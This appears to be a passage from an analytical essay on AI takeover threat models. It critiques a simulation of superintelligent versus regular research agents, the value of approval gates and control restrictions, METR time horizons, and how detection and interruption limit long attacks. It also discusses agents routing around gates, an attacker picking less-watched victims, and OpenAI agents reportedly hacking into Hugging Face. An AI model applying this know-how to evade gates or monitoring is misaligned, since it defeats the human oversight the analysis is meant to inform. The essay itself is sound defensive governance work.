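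| Scenario | Confirmed at the start | Distractors | Units per test | Gates | Mean time, b = 0.1 | Mean time, b = 0.9 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | none | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 300 | 1 | none | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 900 | 1 | none | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 900 | 1 | 10 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
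| Physical | 10% | 900 | 100 | none | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 10% | 900 | 100 | 10 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The top two scenarios differ only in their distractors. Adding 300 distractors makes the regular agent take more than four times as long but slows the superintelligent agent by less than one unit. The multiplier rises from 1.8 to 7.5 entirely because the regular agent gets slower.

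Luuk argues that people who expect a fast takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most ideas are bad, but in physical research that is also when progress needs many slow experiments. An AI could therefore have a large advantage over people and still take a long time. He accepts that the argument fails for purely digital work, where the advantage can be large and the tests quick.

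The dilemma matters less for catastrophic tasks than for the takeoff debate, because a task can be dangerous even without a large multiplier. When the dots are nearly connected, the superintelligent agent takes 12.2 units and the regular agent takes 22. If defenders need 50 units to respond, both agents finish before they can.

### How much the inputs decide

The oracle wastes almost no tests, so its finishing times show roughly how many successes each scenario requires. It finishes the digital scenario in 9.4 units and the physical one in 902. Each success takes one unit in the digital scenario and 100 in the physical one, so both require about nine successes. Dividing the oracle's times by b gives predicted times for the other agents.

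| Scenario | Oracle's time | Predicted, b = 0.9 | Simulated, b = 0.9 | Predicted, b = 0.1 | Simulated, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 9.4 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 94 | 90.3 |
| Physical | 902 | 1,002 | 979 | 9,020 | 8,753 |

The predictions are within about 4% of the simulated times, so once the number of successes is fixed, the random landscape and the prerequisites add very little to the times in these two scenarios. The roughly ninefold advantage comes from the choice to compare a b of 0.9 with a b of 0.1. If the regular agent had a b of 0.3, the advantage would be at most threefold, and with a b of 0.01 it would be at most ninetyfold.

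The gap between digital and physical work also comes largely from the simulation's inputs. The superintelligent agent takes 93 times as long in the physical scenario because each test takes 100 times as long. It needs slightly fewer tests there (9.8) than in the digital scenario (10.5). The fixed test time builds in a hard floor on progress that intelligence can't lower, though Luuk writes that the simulation confirms this floor.

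Luuk estimates that about 5% of randomly chosen tests would succeed in the scenarios with 900 distractors. At that rate (r = 0.05), the fixed-pool formula gives a multiplier of 6.2, well below the simulated 8.6 in the digital scenario. The main reason for the gap is that r falls as the agents use up the productive hypotheses while most of the distractors remain. If ten productive hypotheses start among 900 distractors, r is about 0.01 at first and falls to about 0.001 before the agent finds the last one. The formula gives 8.3 and 8.9 for those two values, and the simulated result lies between them. The 5% estimate may also be too high from the start, since prerequisites hide many of the real hypotheses.

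Against the weakest agents, the multiplier is larger but much further below its ceiling. In the digital scenario, it is 54.5 against the naive agent (ceiling 100) and 77.2 against the random agent (ceiling 1,000). The random agent almost never deliberately chooses a good test, but it also never repeats one. Since it starts with 990 untested hypotheses, counting distractors, it takes at most 990 units, and 814 on average. More distractors would have raised the multiplier, so the 77.2 depends on the size of the pool as well as on the two agents' intelligence.

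Luuk also repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The multiplier between the regular and superintelligent agents changed little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.52. This rules out luck as the reason for the ranking of the scenarios, but all four repetitions share the same assumptions.

### The effect of approval gates

Gates cut the multiplier in the digital scenario from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that gates slow down superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is right in relative terms, since the stronger agent takes 4.9 times as long with gates as without them, and the weaker one 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms, gates delay the weaker agent more. They add about 56 units to the weaker agent's time and 41 to the stronger agent's in the digital scenario, and 1,340 and 867 units respectively in the physical scenario.

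The stronger agent's relative slowdown is large mainly because it needed so little time to begin with. Luuk attributes the slowdown to the agent leaving gates until last, when it "hits a wall of gated nodes", but the order can't be the main reason because a gate takes 20 units whether the agent passes it early or late.

Dividing an agent's added delay by the extra time a gated test takes gives an estimate of how many gates the agent passes. In the digital scenario, a gated test takes 19 units longer than an ordinary one and the superintelligent agent's added delay is 41 units, which gives about 2.2 gates. In the physical scenario, the figures are 400 and 867, which again give about 2.2, so the superintelligent agent passes roughly two of the ten gates. The same calculation gives about three for the regular agent, which probably passes more because some of its random picks land on gated hypotheses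 that turn out to be useless.

These counts are approximate because chance also affects the averages. The random agent's mean time in the physical scenario was 2% shorter with gates than without them, presumably by chance. The estimate for the superintelligent agent is more reliable because gates account for most of its time in the digital scenario and both scenarios yield the same figure.

For defenders, the extra time matters more than the multiplier. Suppose they have a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the work in each unit of time. Based on the mean times, gates reduce the superintelligent agent's chance of finishing in the digital scenario from 81% to 35%, and the regular agent's from 16% to 5%. Gates can therefore matter most against the stronger agent, even though they delay it by fewer units, because without them it would finish before anyone was likely to notice.

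The simulation may understate what gates achieve, because simulated gates always open after the delay, whereas a person asked for approval can refuse or raise the alarm. It may also overstate their effect, because the agents never look for a way around a gate. Each run continues until no improvement is left, so the agents must eventually pass every gate that leads to one. A real attacker who could reach the goal by another route would avoid the gates.

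### What the "regular" agent says about people

The label "regular" suggests an ordinary human researcher, but Luuk didn't measure how often people choose the best available hypothesis, so the value of 0.1 is only a point on a scale. A team of specialists with years of experience might choose far better. Against a team with a b of 0.45, the ceiling for the superintelligent agent would be 2.

The simulation's time units don't correspond to fixed lengths of real time. If a digital test takes one minute, the superintelligent agent needs about ten minutes and the regular agent about an hour and a half. If a test takes a day, they need about ten days and three months. The superintelligent agent is 8.6 times as fast in both cases, but people could respond to an attack that lasts ten days and would probably miss one that lasts ten minutes. To estimate how long a particular task would take, somebody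 would have to supply the length of a test and the number of successes the task requires.

The multiplier also covers only one of the advantages an AI system might have over people. Luuk's agents choose instantly, run one test at a time and take the same time per test, so the comparison leaves out differences in speed and number of copies. If a machine chose as well as the superintelligent agent and also ran each digital test ten times as fast as its human competitors, it would finish 86 times as fast as they would. Luuk's ceiling would still hold, because it limits only the advantage from choosing better.

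### Skill that changes during the search

In the simulation, b stays constant throughout, and no agent can choose worse than at random. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) describes an experiment in which both assumptions fail. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, had to work out an unknown equation from measurements they chose. The curve was smooth except for a narrow peak that covered 7% of the range of one input, and the starting data missed it. Each model had 12 rounds of two measurements and attempted the task with 32 different peaks.

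Claude took at least one measurement in the peak region in 59% of trials and GPT in 3%, whereas random sampling would have done so in 82%. Both models tended to measure where their leading equations disagreed, and GPT followed this pattern more closely than Claude. Before a model had measured in the peak region, its top-ranked equation predicted a peak in fewer than 1% of rounds. The leading equations disagreed most inside that region in only 0.8% of rounds for Claude and 2% for GPT, so the models had little reason to measure there. Claude found the full equation in seven of the 32 trials, and GPT in none.

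Cang ran another 32 trials with Claude. Across all 64 trials, Claude found the equation every time it had measured at least three positions inside the peak region. On Luuk's scale, the same system would score below zero while searching for the peak and close to one after finding it.

Cang's results show that a system's skill can depend heavily on the stage of the work. They don't establish how well such systems usually choose experiments, because Cang designed the task so that a common research strategy would fail, and the models could not run code. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise argue that AI's benefits vary between fields and stages of research, with strong tools for designing molecules, for example, and subtler help in generating questions. A modeller could represent the variation between stages by giving the agent a different b at each one, in which case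 the slowest stages would account for most of the time.

### What the simulation leaves out

The agents test one hypothesis at a time, although a large project would test many at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a 2023 working paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, contains an economic model of a similar search in which the researcher can test candidates, such as possible drugs, one at a time or in batches. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success, and the researcher starts with the most promising. A batch takes only as long as a single test but costs more than testing one by one, because the researcher can't stop at the first success.

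Running tests in batches would help the weaker of Luuk's two agents more. It needs about 90 tests in the digital scenario, so running them ten at a time would take about nine rounds if early results didn't change what it should test next. That is slightly less than the 10.5 units that the stronger agent takes by itself. The stronger agent wastes few tests, so it would gain only where its successes don't depend on one another.

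Luuk replies that parallel tests don't shorten a chain of dependent ones, and that a large testing programme requires resources and permissions, which he counts as control. This is a good answer for laboratory work but a weaker one for digital tests, where capacity may be cheap. He accepts that digital tests can run quickly and in parallel.

When the search stops also makes a large difference. Luuk's agents continue until they have made every improvement they can reach, while the researcher in Agrawal and colleagues' model stops at the first success. If a physical task needed only one success, the superintelligent agent would take about 110 units on average, compared with 979 in the simulation. Most catastrophic tasks would presumably need several successes, but whoever was carrying out the task would stop once they reached the goal.

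Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest assumption. A very capable system might invent a faster kind of test, but he argues that it would have to validate the new test using the old kind. This validation would take time, though the new test could still save time overall. If the superintelligent agent in the physical scenario spent 200 units developing a method that halved the length of every test, the rest of its work would take about 490 units instead of 979, and it would finish in 690. The method would save time as long as developing it took less time than about five ordinary tests. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, better predictions also make it more worthwhile to invest in testing capacity, so tests may well become faster as AI improves. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could speed up later tests a great deal and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

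Each simulated test gives a yes or a no about a single hypothesis, but real results often contain more information. In Cang's experiment, a measurement near the edge of the peak differed only slightly from the smooth curve, while one near the centre was far above it, and the strength of the signal affected whether the model proposed a peak. Richer results can reduce the number of tests by more than a constant factor, which is the most Luuk expects. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is correct, testing them individually in random order takes about 500 tests on average. If each test can show which half of the remaining hypotheses contains the correct one, as in the example of the glue, ten tests are enough. With a million hypotheses the numbers are about 500,000 and 20, so the saving grows with the number of hypotheses. Some real tasks may not allow such tests.

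The agents also learn nothing about the value of one hypothesis from testing another, except when confirming a hypothesis unlocks those that depend on it. The working AI research system described in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) already uses validated findings to guide which related hypotheses it tries next. Agrawal and colleagues also allow for tests that are unlikely to succeed but improve later predictions.

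Luuk answers that learning can't improve the superintelligent agent's choices by much, because his oracle, which makes the best immediate choice every time, is only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast. This is correct if every useful hypothesis needs its own test. But if each experiment could confirm a theory that settled three hypotheses, nine hypotheses would need only three tests, and even the oracle's time would no longer be a minimum.

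Bostrom's more radical version of this objection is that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk points to the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. This shows how long confirmation can take when people want certainty. But someone building a device can act on an unconfirmed prediction and learn whether it was right by seeing if the device works, which may take much less time.

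Finally, the simulation has no rival agents or defenders, and the gates stay where they are, so Luuk's completion times are for an unopposed project. He lists competitive races among his omissions and says that active defences could slow down digital work.

### Limiting intelligence, knowledge or control

Luuk concludes that AI governance should prioritize restricting control and knowledge over limiting intelligence. He asks governments to require audits of what AI systems connected to infrastructure can do, and to make critical actions depend on secure hardware and approval from more than one person. He also says that developers should have their systems give advice by default and require explicit approval before acting, and that infrastructure operators should divide up sensitive knowledge so that no single system can access all of it.

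Part of the argument rests on a formula for a system's impact on the world, which he calls competence:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

I, K and C are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. The first term represents what a system can achieve by discovering new things, the second represents what it can achieve with existing know-how, and the third represents what control makes possible without either. Luuk defends the third term by citing leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm.

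With all three scores at 1, the total is 3. Removing all intelligence leaves 2, removing all knowledge leaves 1, and removing all control leaves 0. The formula therefore ranks the three factors in the same order as the policy, regardless of the simulation's results. Luuk describes the formula as a way to keep the factors separate and says it isn't a calibrated law, so it isn't independent evidence for the ranking.

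A system may also gain control that nobody granted it. Luuk counts hacking as one way of doing so, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access this way. Restricting a system's permissions may therefore not be enough. Luuk considers a strong form of this worry, that every complex system has a flaw a superintelligence will find. If so, he says, controls would ultimately be futile and only the superintelligence's own goals could protect us. He replies that the attacker must find the flaw, have the access needed to exploit it and act before anyone responds, and that whether it can do so depends on the particular system. This is reasonable, but it makes the value of controls an empirical question that can't be answered with a simulation that has fixed gates.

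The simulation's own numbers don't favour control over intelligence. The table shows how much each measure would delay the superintelligent agent.

| Measure | Added time, digital | Added time, physical |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten gates | 41 units | 867 units |
| Reduce b from 0.9 to 0.1 | 80 units | 7,774 units |

The comparison depends on how long the gates are. Gates lasting 37 or 38 ordinary tests would delay the agent as much as the reduction in b does, if it still passed about two of them. The simulated gates last 20 tests in the digital scenario and five in the physical one. Luuk chose both these lengths and the levels of b, so the comparison doesn't show that either measure is more effective in general.

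He acknowledges that lowering intelligence causes substantial delays in every scenario, but gives several reasons for preferring the alternatives. He argues that in a fast takeoff, no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system improved itself, so protection would have to be in place beforehand. In a slow takeoff, controls would have time to work. But developers can also limit intelligence beforehand, by not training or releasing a more capable system, so this argument gives no reason to prefer either option. A stronger reason, which he takes from Bostrom, is that a deliberately weakened system is less useful, so somebody else would build a more capable one. He admits that the same commercial pressure works against approval gates, because they also slow down legitimate work. He also notes that a less intelligent system could still do harm with existing know-how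 and enough control, which is a good reason to have gates whether or not intelligence is limited.

The evidence that restricting knowledge slows an agent is less clear. Luuk says that scenarios with little initial knowledge take longer even for superintelligent agents, and that this confirms the value of restricting knowledge. But in his figures for scenarios without gates and with the same test time, the superintelligent agent finishes sooner when it knows less. It takes 10.5 units when it starts with 10% of the hypotheses confirmed, and 12.2 or 13.1 when it starts with 70%. The physical scenarios take far longer because their tests take longer.

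These scenarios also differ in their distractors and interactions, so they aren't a fair test of knowledge. Luuk ran a better test, changing only the initial knowledge. Agents with less knowledge took longer, but he didn't publish the figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The agents also ended with different scores, so some of the extra time may have gone into further improvements.

The recommendation to use gates doesn't depend much on these simulations, because a compulsory wait takes as long for a more capable agent as for a less capable one, provided that neither can get around it. Luuk thinks gates are least reliable where they would be most useful, in digital systems where an agent can act as soon as it gains access. His examples are automated financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems that need only the right password or access key. He therefore suggests adding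 a physical step, such as a key that someone has to turn.

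## Failures, retries and interruptions

When an agent in Luuk's simulation tests a useless hypothesis, it loses only the time the test took and knows immediately that the test failed. Real failures can do much more damage. A mistake in the first week of a project may stay hidden until the tenth week and ruin everything built on it, or somebody may shut the project down before it finishes.

If a worker finds out only at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded, the expected time to finish a job is the length of one attempt divided by the chance of success. A ten-hour job that succeeds half the time takes 20 hours on average, and one that succeeds one time in ten takes 100 hours. The chance of success usually falls as jobs get longer, so an estimate that ignores failure underestimates the time most for the largest projects.

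### What METR measures

Most of the evidence on how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer comes from METR's time horizons. For each of many tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt it, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs an AI agent on it several times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts those success rates.

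The hours in a time horizon describe the task, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model of calendar time needs both this speed factor, which determines how long an attempt lasts, and the horizon, which helps determine how many attempts the system needs.

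Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than eleven times the lower limit. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its ability ends. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview has the same problem.

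METR published a further assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities in its full title as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week would be a horizon of about 40 hours, but this figure is second-hand and rounded. The calculations below use 16 hours, the top of the range that METR considered reliable on the older tasks.

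*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the older set, which has 228 software tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and a 10,000-hour project is more than 300 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way beyond 30 hours.

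### A constant failure rate, or a falling one

Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of METR's results. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, however far it has got, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every hour, however old it is. If the 50% horizon is h hours, the chance of completing a task of length L is

2^(−L/h)

With a horizon of 16 hours, the agent has a 95.8% chance of getting through any one hour without failing. It completes half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks.

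Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons tests whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was a quarter to a sixth, and in the table above it is about a tenth for Opus 4.6. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

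AI agents also seem to succeed on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research in October 2026. Agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The second group is about twice as long, so a constant failure rate predicts 46% of 46%, or 21%. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, and the prediction for the second was 5%. Staff may have given agents only the easier of the longer assignments, which would make success appear to fall less with task length than it does.

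Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during the task:

2^(−(L/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the work. Hamilton's estimates of κ, all uncertain, were 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right that the failure rate falls.

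METR's curve is logistic and differs in shape from the other two. The table compares all three for a horizon of 16 hours. The second curve has κ = 0.7, which makes its 80% horizon a fifth of its 50% horizon. The logistic curve has the same ratio.

| Task length | Constant rate | Falling rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| 20 hours | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
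| 160 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 10,000 hours | about 10⁻¹⁸⁸ | about 10⁻²⁷ | 0.4% |

The choice of curve makes little difference for 20-hour tasks, but for 10,000-hour tasks the estimated chance of success ranges from 1 in 257 to practically zero. The older METR data stop at about 30 hours, so they can't be used to tell which estimate is right.

An agent's failure rate can appear to fall during a task even if the agent isn't learning as it works. For example, suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a horizon of 64 hours, and half suit it badly, with a horizon of 4 hours. If the failure rate is constant within each group, the agent completes 45% of all 16-hour tasks and 36% of all 32-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 16-hour figure would give only 20% at 32 hours. The rate appears to fall because nearly all runs still going after 16 hours are on tasks that suit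 the agent. This matters for retries because an agent that failed through bad luck has a good chance next time, but one that is badly suited to the task will probably fail again.

### One run or many checked pieces

In Ord's model, an AI with a 16-hour horizon that attempts a 10,000-hour task in one run succeeds with probability 2^(−625) (first figure in the bottom row of the table). No number of copies or speed factor would make the attempt worthwhile.

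The same project could also be divided into 625 pieces of 16 hours each. The agent fails at these pieces half the time, but if it notices every failure and repeats the piece, each piece takes two attempts on average. The whole project then takes 20,000 hours, only twice the original workload. Human organisations finish projects of this size in much the same way, by testing parts as they go and redoing the ones that don't work.

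METR similarly doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the work splits trivially into independent pieces. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. The failure formula should therefore use the length of the longest stretch of work that has to succeed as a unit before anyone can check it. That stretch could be far shorter than the project's total workload.

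If a task is split into shorter pieces, each failure wastes less work, but more checks are needed. The table assumes the constant failure rate, and its last column adds one hour of checking after each attempt.

| Length of each piece | Chance of success | Total hours, free checks | Total hours, one hour per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 10,443 | 20,885 |
| 4 hours | 84% | 11,892 | 14,865 |
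| 16 hours | 50% | 20,000 | 21,250 |
| 40 hours | 18% | 56,569 | 57,983 |
| 80 hours | 3% | 320,000 | 324,000 |

If each check takes this much labour, four-hour pieces need the least total labour of the five choices. One-hour pieces would save about 1,450 hours of repeated work but add about 7,500 hours of checks. If the project can't be divided into pieces shorter than 80 hours, it takes more than twenty times as much labour as with four-hour pieces. A longer horizon helps most in that situation. With a 40-hour horizon, an 80-hour piece would succeed one time in four, and the project would need 40,000 hours, not counting checks.

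Splitting the work into 625 pieces does not raise the probability of success if the agent never checks them. Every piece then has to succeed on the first attempt, so the probability is still 2^(−625).

### Why noticing errors matters more than speed

The calculation above assumes that the agent notices every failure. Suppose that it misses some, and that a single bad piece ruins the project. With 16-hour pieces, the chance that all 625 accepted pieces are sound depends on the share of failures it notices as follows:

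| Failed pieces noticed | Chance that the whole project is sound |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 54% |
| 99.99% | 94% |

The labour is between 18,000 and 20,000 hours in every row. Doubling a system's speed halves the time this takes but does not change its chance of success. Reducing the failures it misses from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raises that chance from one in 500 to better than even. Extra speed would make up for missed failures only if somebody could tell at the end whether the project had worked and was willing to start again, which in the second row would mean about 500 times.

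In real projects, missed mistakes usually do less damage than this. If an agent notices 99% of its failures, it accepts about six bad pieces. If each one is discovered ten pieces later, when something that depends on it breaks, and the agent has to redo all ten at 32 hours each, the six mistakes add about 2,000 hours, or 10% of the total. The same error rate can ruin a project or slow it slightly, depending on whether mistakes show up while there is still time to correct them. A catastrophic task that allows only one attempt at its last step would be closer to the case where a missed mistake ruins the project, at least for that step.

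Some evidence on how well current systems notice their own errors comes from Kwa and colleagues, who read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model released about a year later. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. These counts slightly understate the progress, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

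More recent evidence is mixed. TechRadar, reporting on the OpenAI figures, says agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Newsroom America describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent can check software by running it, but it can't check a research plan that way. Much of a novel project consists of decisions that are similarly hard to check, and a bad one may produce no visible failure for a long time.

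### When retrying doesn't help

The figure of 20,000 hours also assumes that every retry has a 50% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Nguyen and Fithian tested a similar assumption by counting how many sets of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task were unanimous, meaning that all the runs succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been unanimous, but 83% were.

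METR gives the example of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 625 pieces divided in the same way, the agent would complete about 208 at the first attempt, need a few tries for another 208, and never complete the remaining 208, however often it repeated them. The project would then stop, rather than take twice the labour, unless the agent could work around the pieces it couldn't complete, divide them differently, or get help from a person or another system.

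No one has a good measurement of how often agents on a long project get past a piece they keep failing. A different model may succeed where the first one failed, but Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. A modeller could treat the share of pieces that agents cannot do as a separate input and ask how many of them the project can do without.

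Horizons also look shorter in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents used inside AI companies reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the project. In one of its comparisons, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's regular maintainers. Naam's gaps are more than 30-fold, so this would explain much of the difference but probably not all.

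In the checked-pieces model, a short horizon doesn't rule out a long project. 16-minute pieces with an 80% success rate need only 1.25 attempts each on average. But a 10,000-hour project would have 37,500 of them, and somebody or something would have to specify them all, check them and fit them together.

### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run a longer exercise that can test the formula. It is a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, Ord's formula predicts success in 42% of runs. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the exercise in three of ten runs, and in May a newer version completed it in six.

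Both results fit the prediction, but ten runs are too few to test it well. If the true rate were 42%, an agent would succeed three times or fewer in about a third of sets of ten runs, and six times or more in about a fifth. The April result is compatible with any true rate between about 7% and 65%, and the May result with any between about 26% and 88%. The improvement from three successes to six could also be due to chance, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least three more successes nearly one time in five.

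The exercise can't distinguish a constant failure rate from a falling one either, because its length is close to the assumed horizon and a falling rate gives a similar prediction, 44%. A simulation that took a person 160 hours would distinguish them much better. The horizon is also uncertain, since METR's figure of 16 hours for this model was a minimum. With a horizon of 40 hours, the prediction rises to 71%.

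If all 32 steps are equally hard, an agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts gets through each step 96.3% of the time, and one that succeeds in six of ten does so 98.4% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the success rate of the whole chain, so results on long exercises can change quickly between versions that look similar on short tests.

The simulated network had no active defenders trying to detect or remove the agent, so the success rates describe an unopposed attack. METR's tasks have a similar gap. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes.

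Defenders would make retries dangerous. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts and can keep trying will almost certainly succeed in the end, if its attempts are independent. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack for good, the overall chance is

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

For an agent with a 60% success rate, the chance is 75%. The better agent keeps more of its advantage because it makes fewer mistakes that someone could notice. These figures leave out the chance that defenders catch an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, so the true chances would be lower.

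### If somebody stops the work

Others may also end a project that is going well, by detecting it, cutting off its access to computers or shutting the system down. The simplest model assumes that this is equally likely to happen on any day. If the average time until it happens is m days, a task that takes T days finishes with probability

e^(−T/m)

where e is about 2.718. With a mean of 10 days, a 4-day task finishes 67% of the time and a 19-day task 15% of the time. Failures make this worse because retries take time. If retries double a 4-day task to 8 days, its chance of finishing falls to 45%.

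An interruption doesn't always end a project. If the system saved its work and can resume elsewhere, it loses only the time until it resumes. If it has to start from the beginning after each interruption, the 4-day task takes 4.9 days on average, but the 19-day task takes 57 days, even if each restart is immediate. The longer task is delayed so much more because any one attempt is unlikely to run for 19 days without an interruption.

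The mean of 10 days is only an illustration. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collects two sets of data that bear on it. One comes from the security company Mandiant, which reported how long intruders had been inside a computer system before anyone detected them. In 2025 the median was 14 days. The other covers the planning of terrorist acts in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Of 1,360 cases, 272 had usable dates. A quarter of those took up to 20 days, half up to 95 and three quarters up to 285. (Zhang gives the interquartile range as 20 to 95 days, but by his own quartiles it runs from 20 to 285, and 95 is the median.)

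The table treats each median as if it came from a constant daily chance of interruption.

| Basis for the rate | Mean time to interruption | 4-day task finishes | 19-day task finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 days | 67% | 15% |
| Intrusions, median 14 days | 20 days | 82% | 39% |
| Planning, median 95 days | 137 days | 97% | 87% |

The chance of finishing a 19-day task varies almost sixfold across the three rates, none of which directly measures how soon someone would stop the task. Planning times show that plotters have often prepared for months, but they are weaker evidence that authorities need months to intervene, because there may have been nobody close to stopping the plotters. Mandiant's figures measure the time to detection, but only for intrusions that were eventually discovered. They also leave out any preparation before the intruder got in and the time needed to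 respond after detection. Zhang treats both sets of figures as rough proxies.

The intrusion data don't fit a constant detection rate. With a median of 14 days, a constant rate would mean that defenders detected 29% of intruders within a week and that only one in about 8,000 lasted more than six months. In Mandiant's data, defenders detected about 42% within a week, but around 12% lasted more than six months. Evidently, either some victims watch their systems much more closely than others, or some intruders are much better at hiding. A capable attacker who could tell which victims were less watchful would choose one of them, so the average rate over all victims would overstate that attacker's risk of detection.

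### When defenders also use AI

These data all come from a period when people did most of the attacking and defending. The chance of finishing depends only on the ratio of T to m. If AI makes both the attack and its detection ten times as fast, the 19-day task takes 1.9 days, the mean time to detection is one day, and the chance of finishing is still 15%. If detection becomes only twice as fast, the chance rises to 68%.

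Zhang gives reasons to expect defenders to lag. Attackers need only one success, while defenders must guard every route. Current AI tools aren't reliable enough for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. An attacker can use an agent that fails half the time, but the operator of a hospital or a power grid can't easily accept one that shuts down the wrong machine. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

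For a long task, however, the argument that an attacker needs only one success partly reverses, because the defenders need to notice only one of the attacker's steps. If each step has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away, an attacker who must complete 32 steps gets through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time.

That calculation doesn't depend on elapsed time, which points to a weakness in the interruption model's constant daily rate. A constant rate suits detection that depends on elapsed time, such as a weekly review of logs, and there speed helps the attacker a great deal. But if defenders detect an attack by what the attacker does, doing the same things ten times as fast doesn't make detection less likely. It only leaves defenders less time to act on the alarm. A fuller model would give each action a chance of raising the alarm, then add the time defenders need to respond. Automated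 monitoring could make an alarm more likely, but the response would stay slow wherever a person has to approve it.

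## Which assumptions decide the answer

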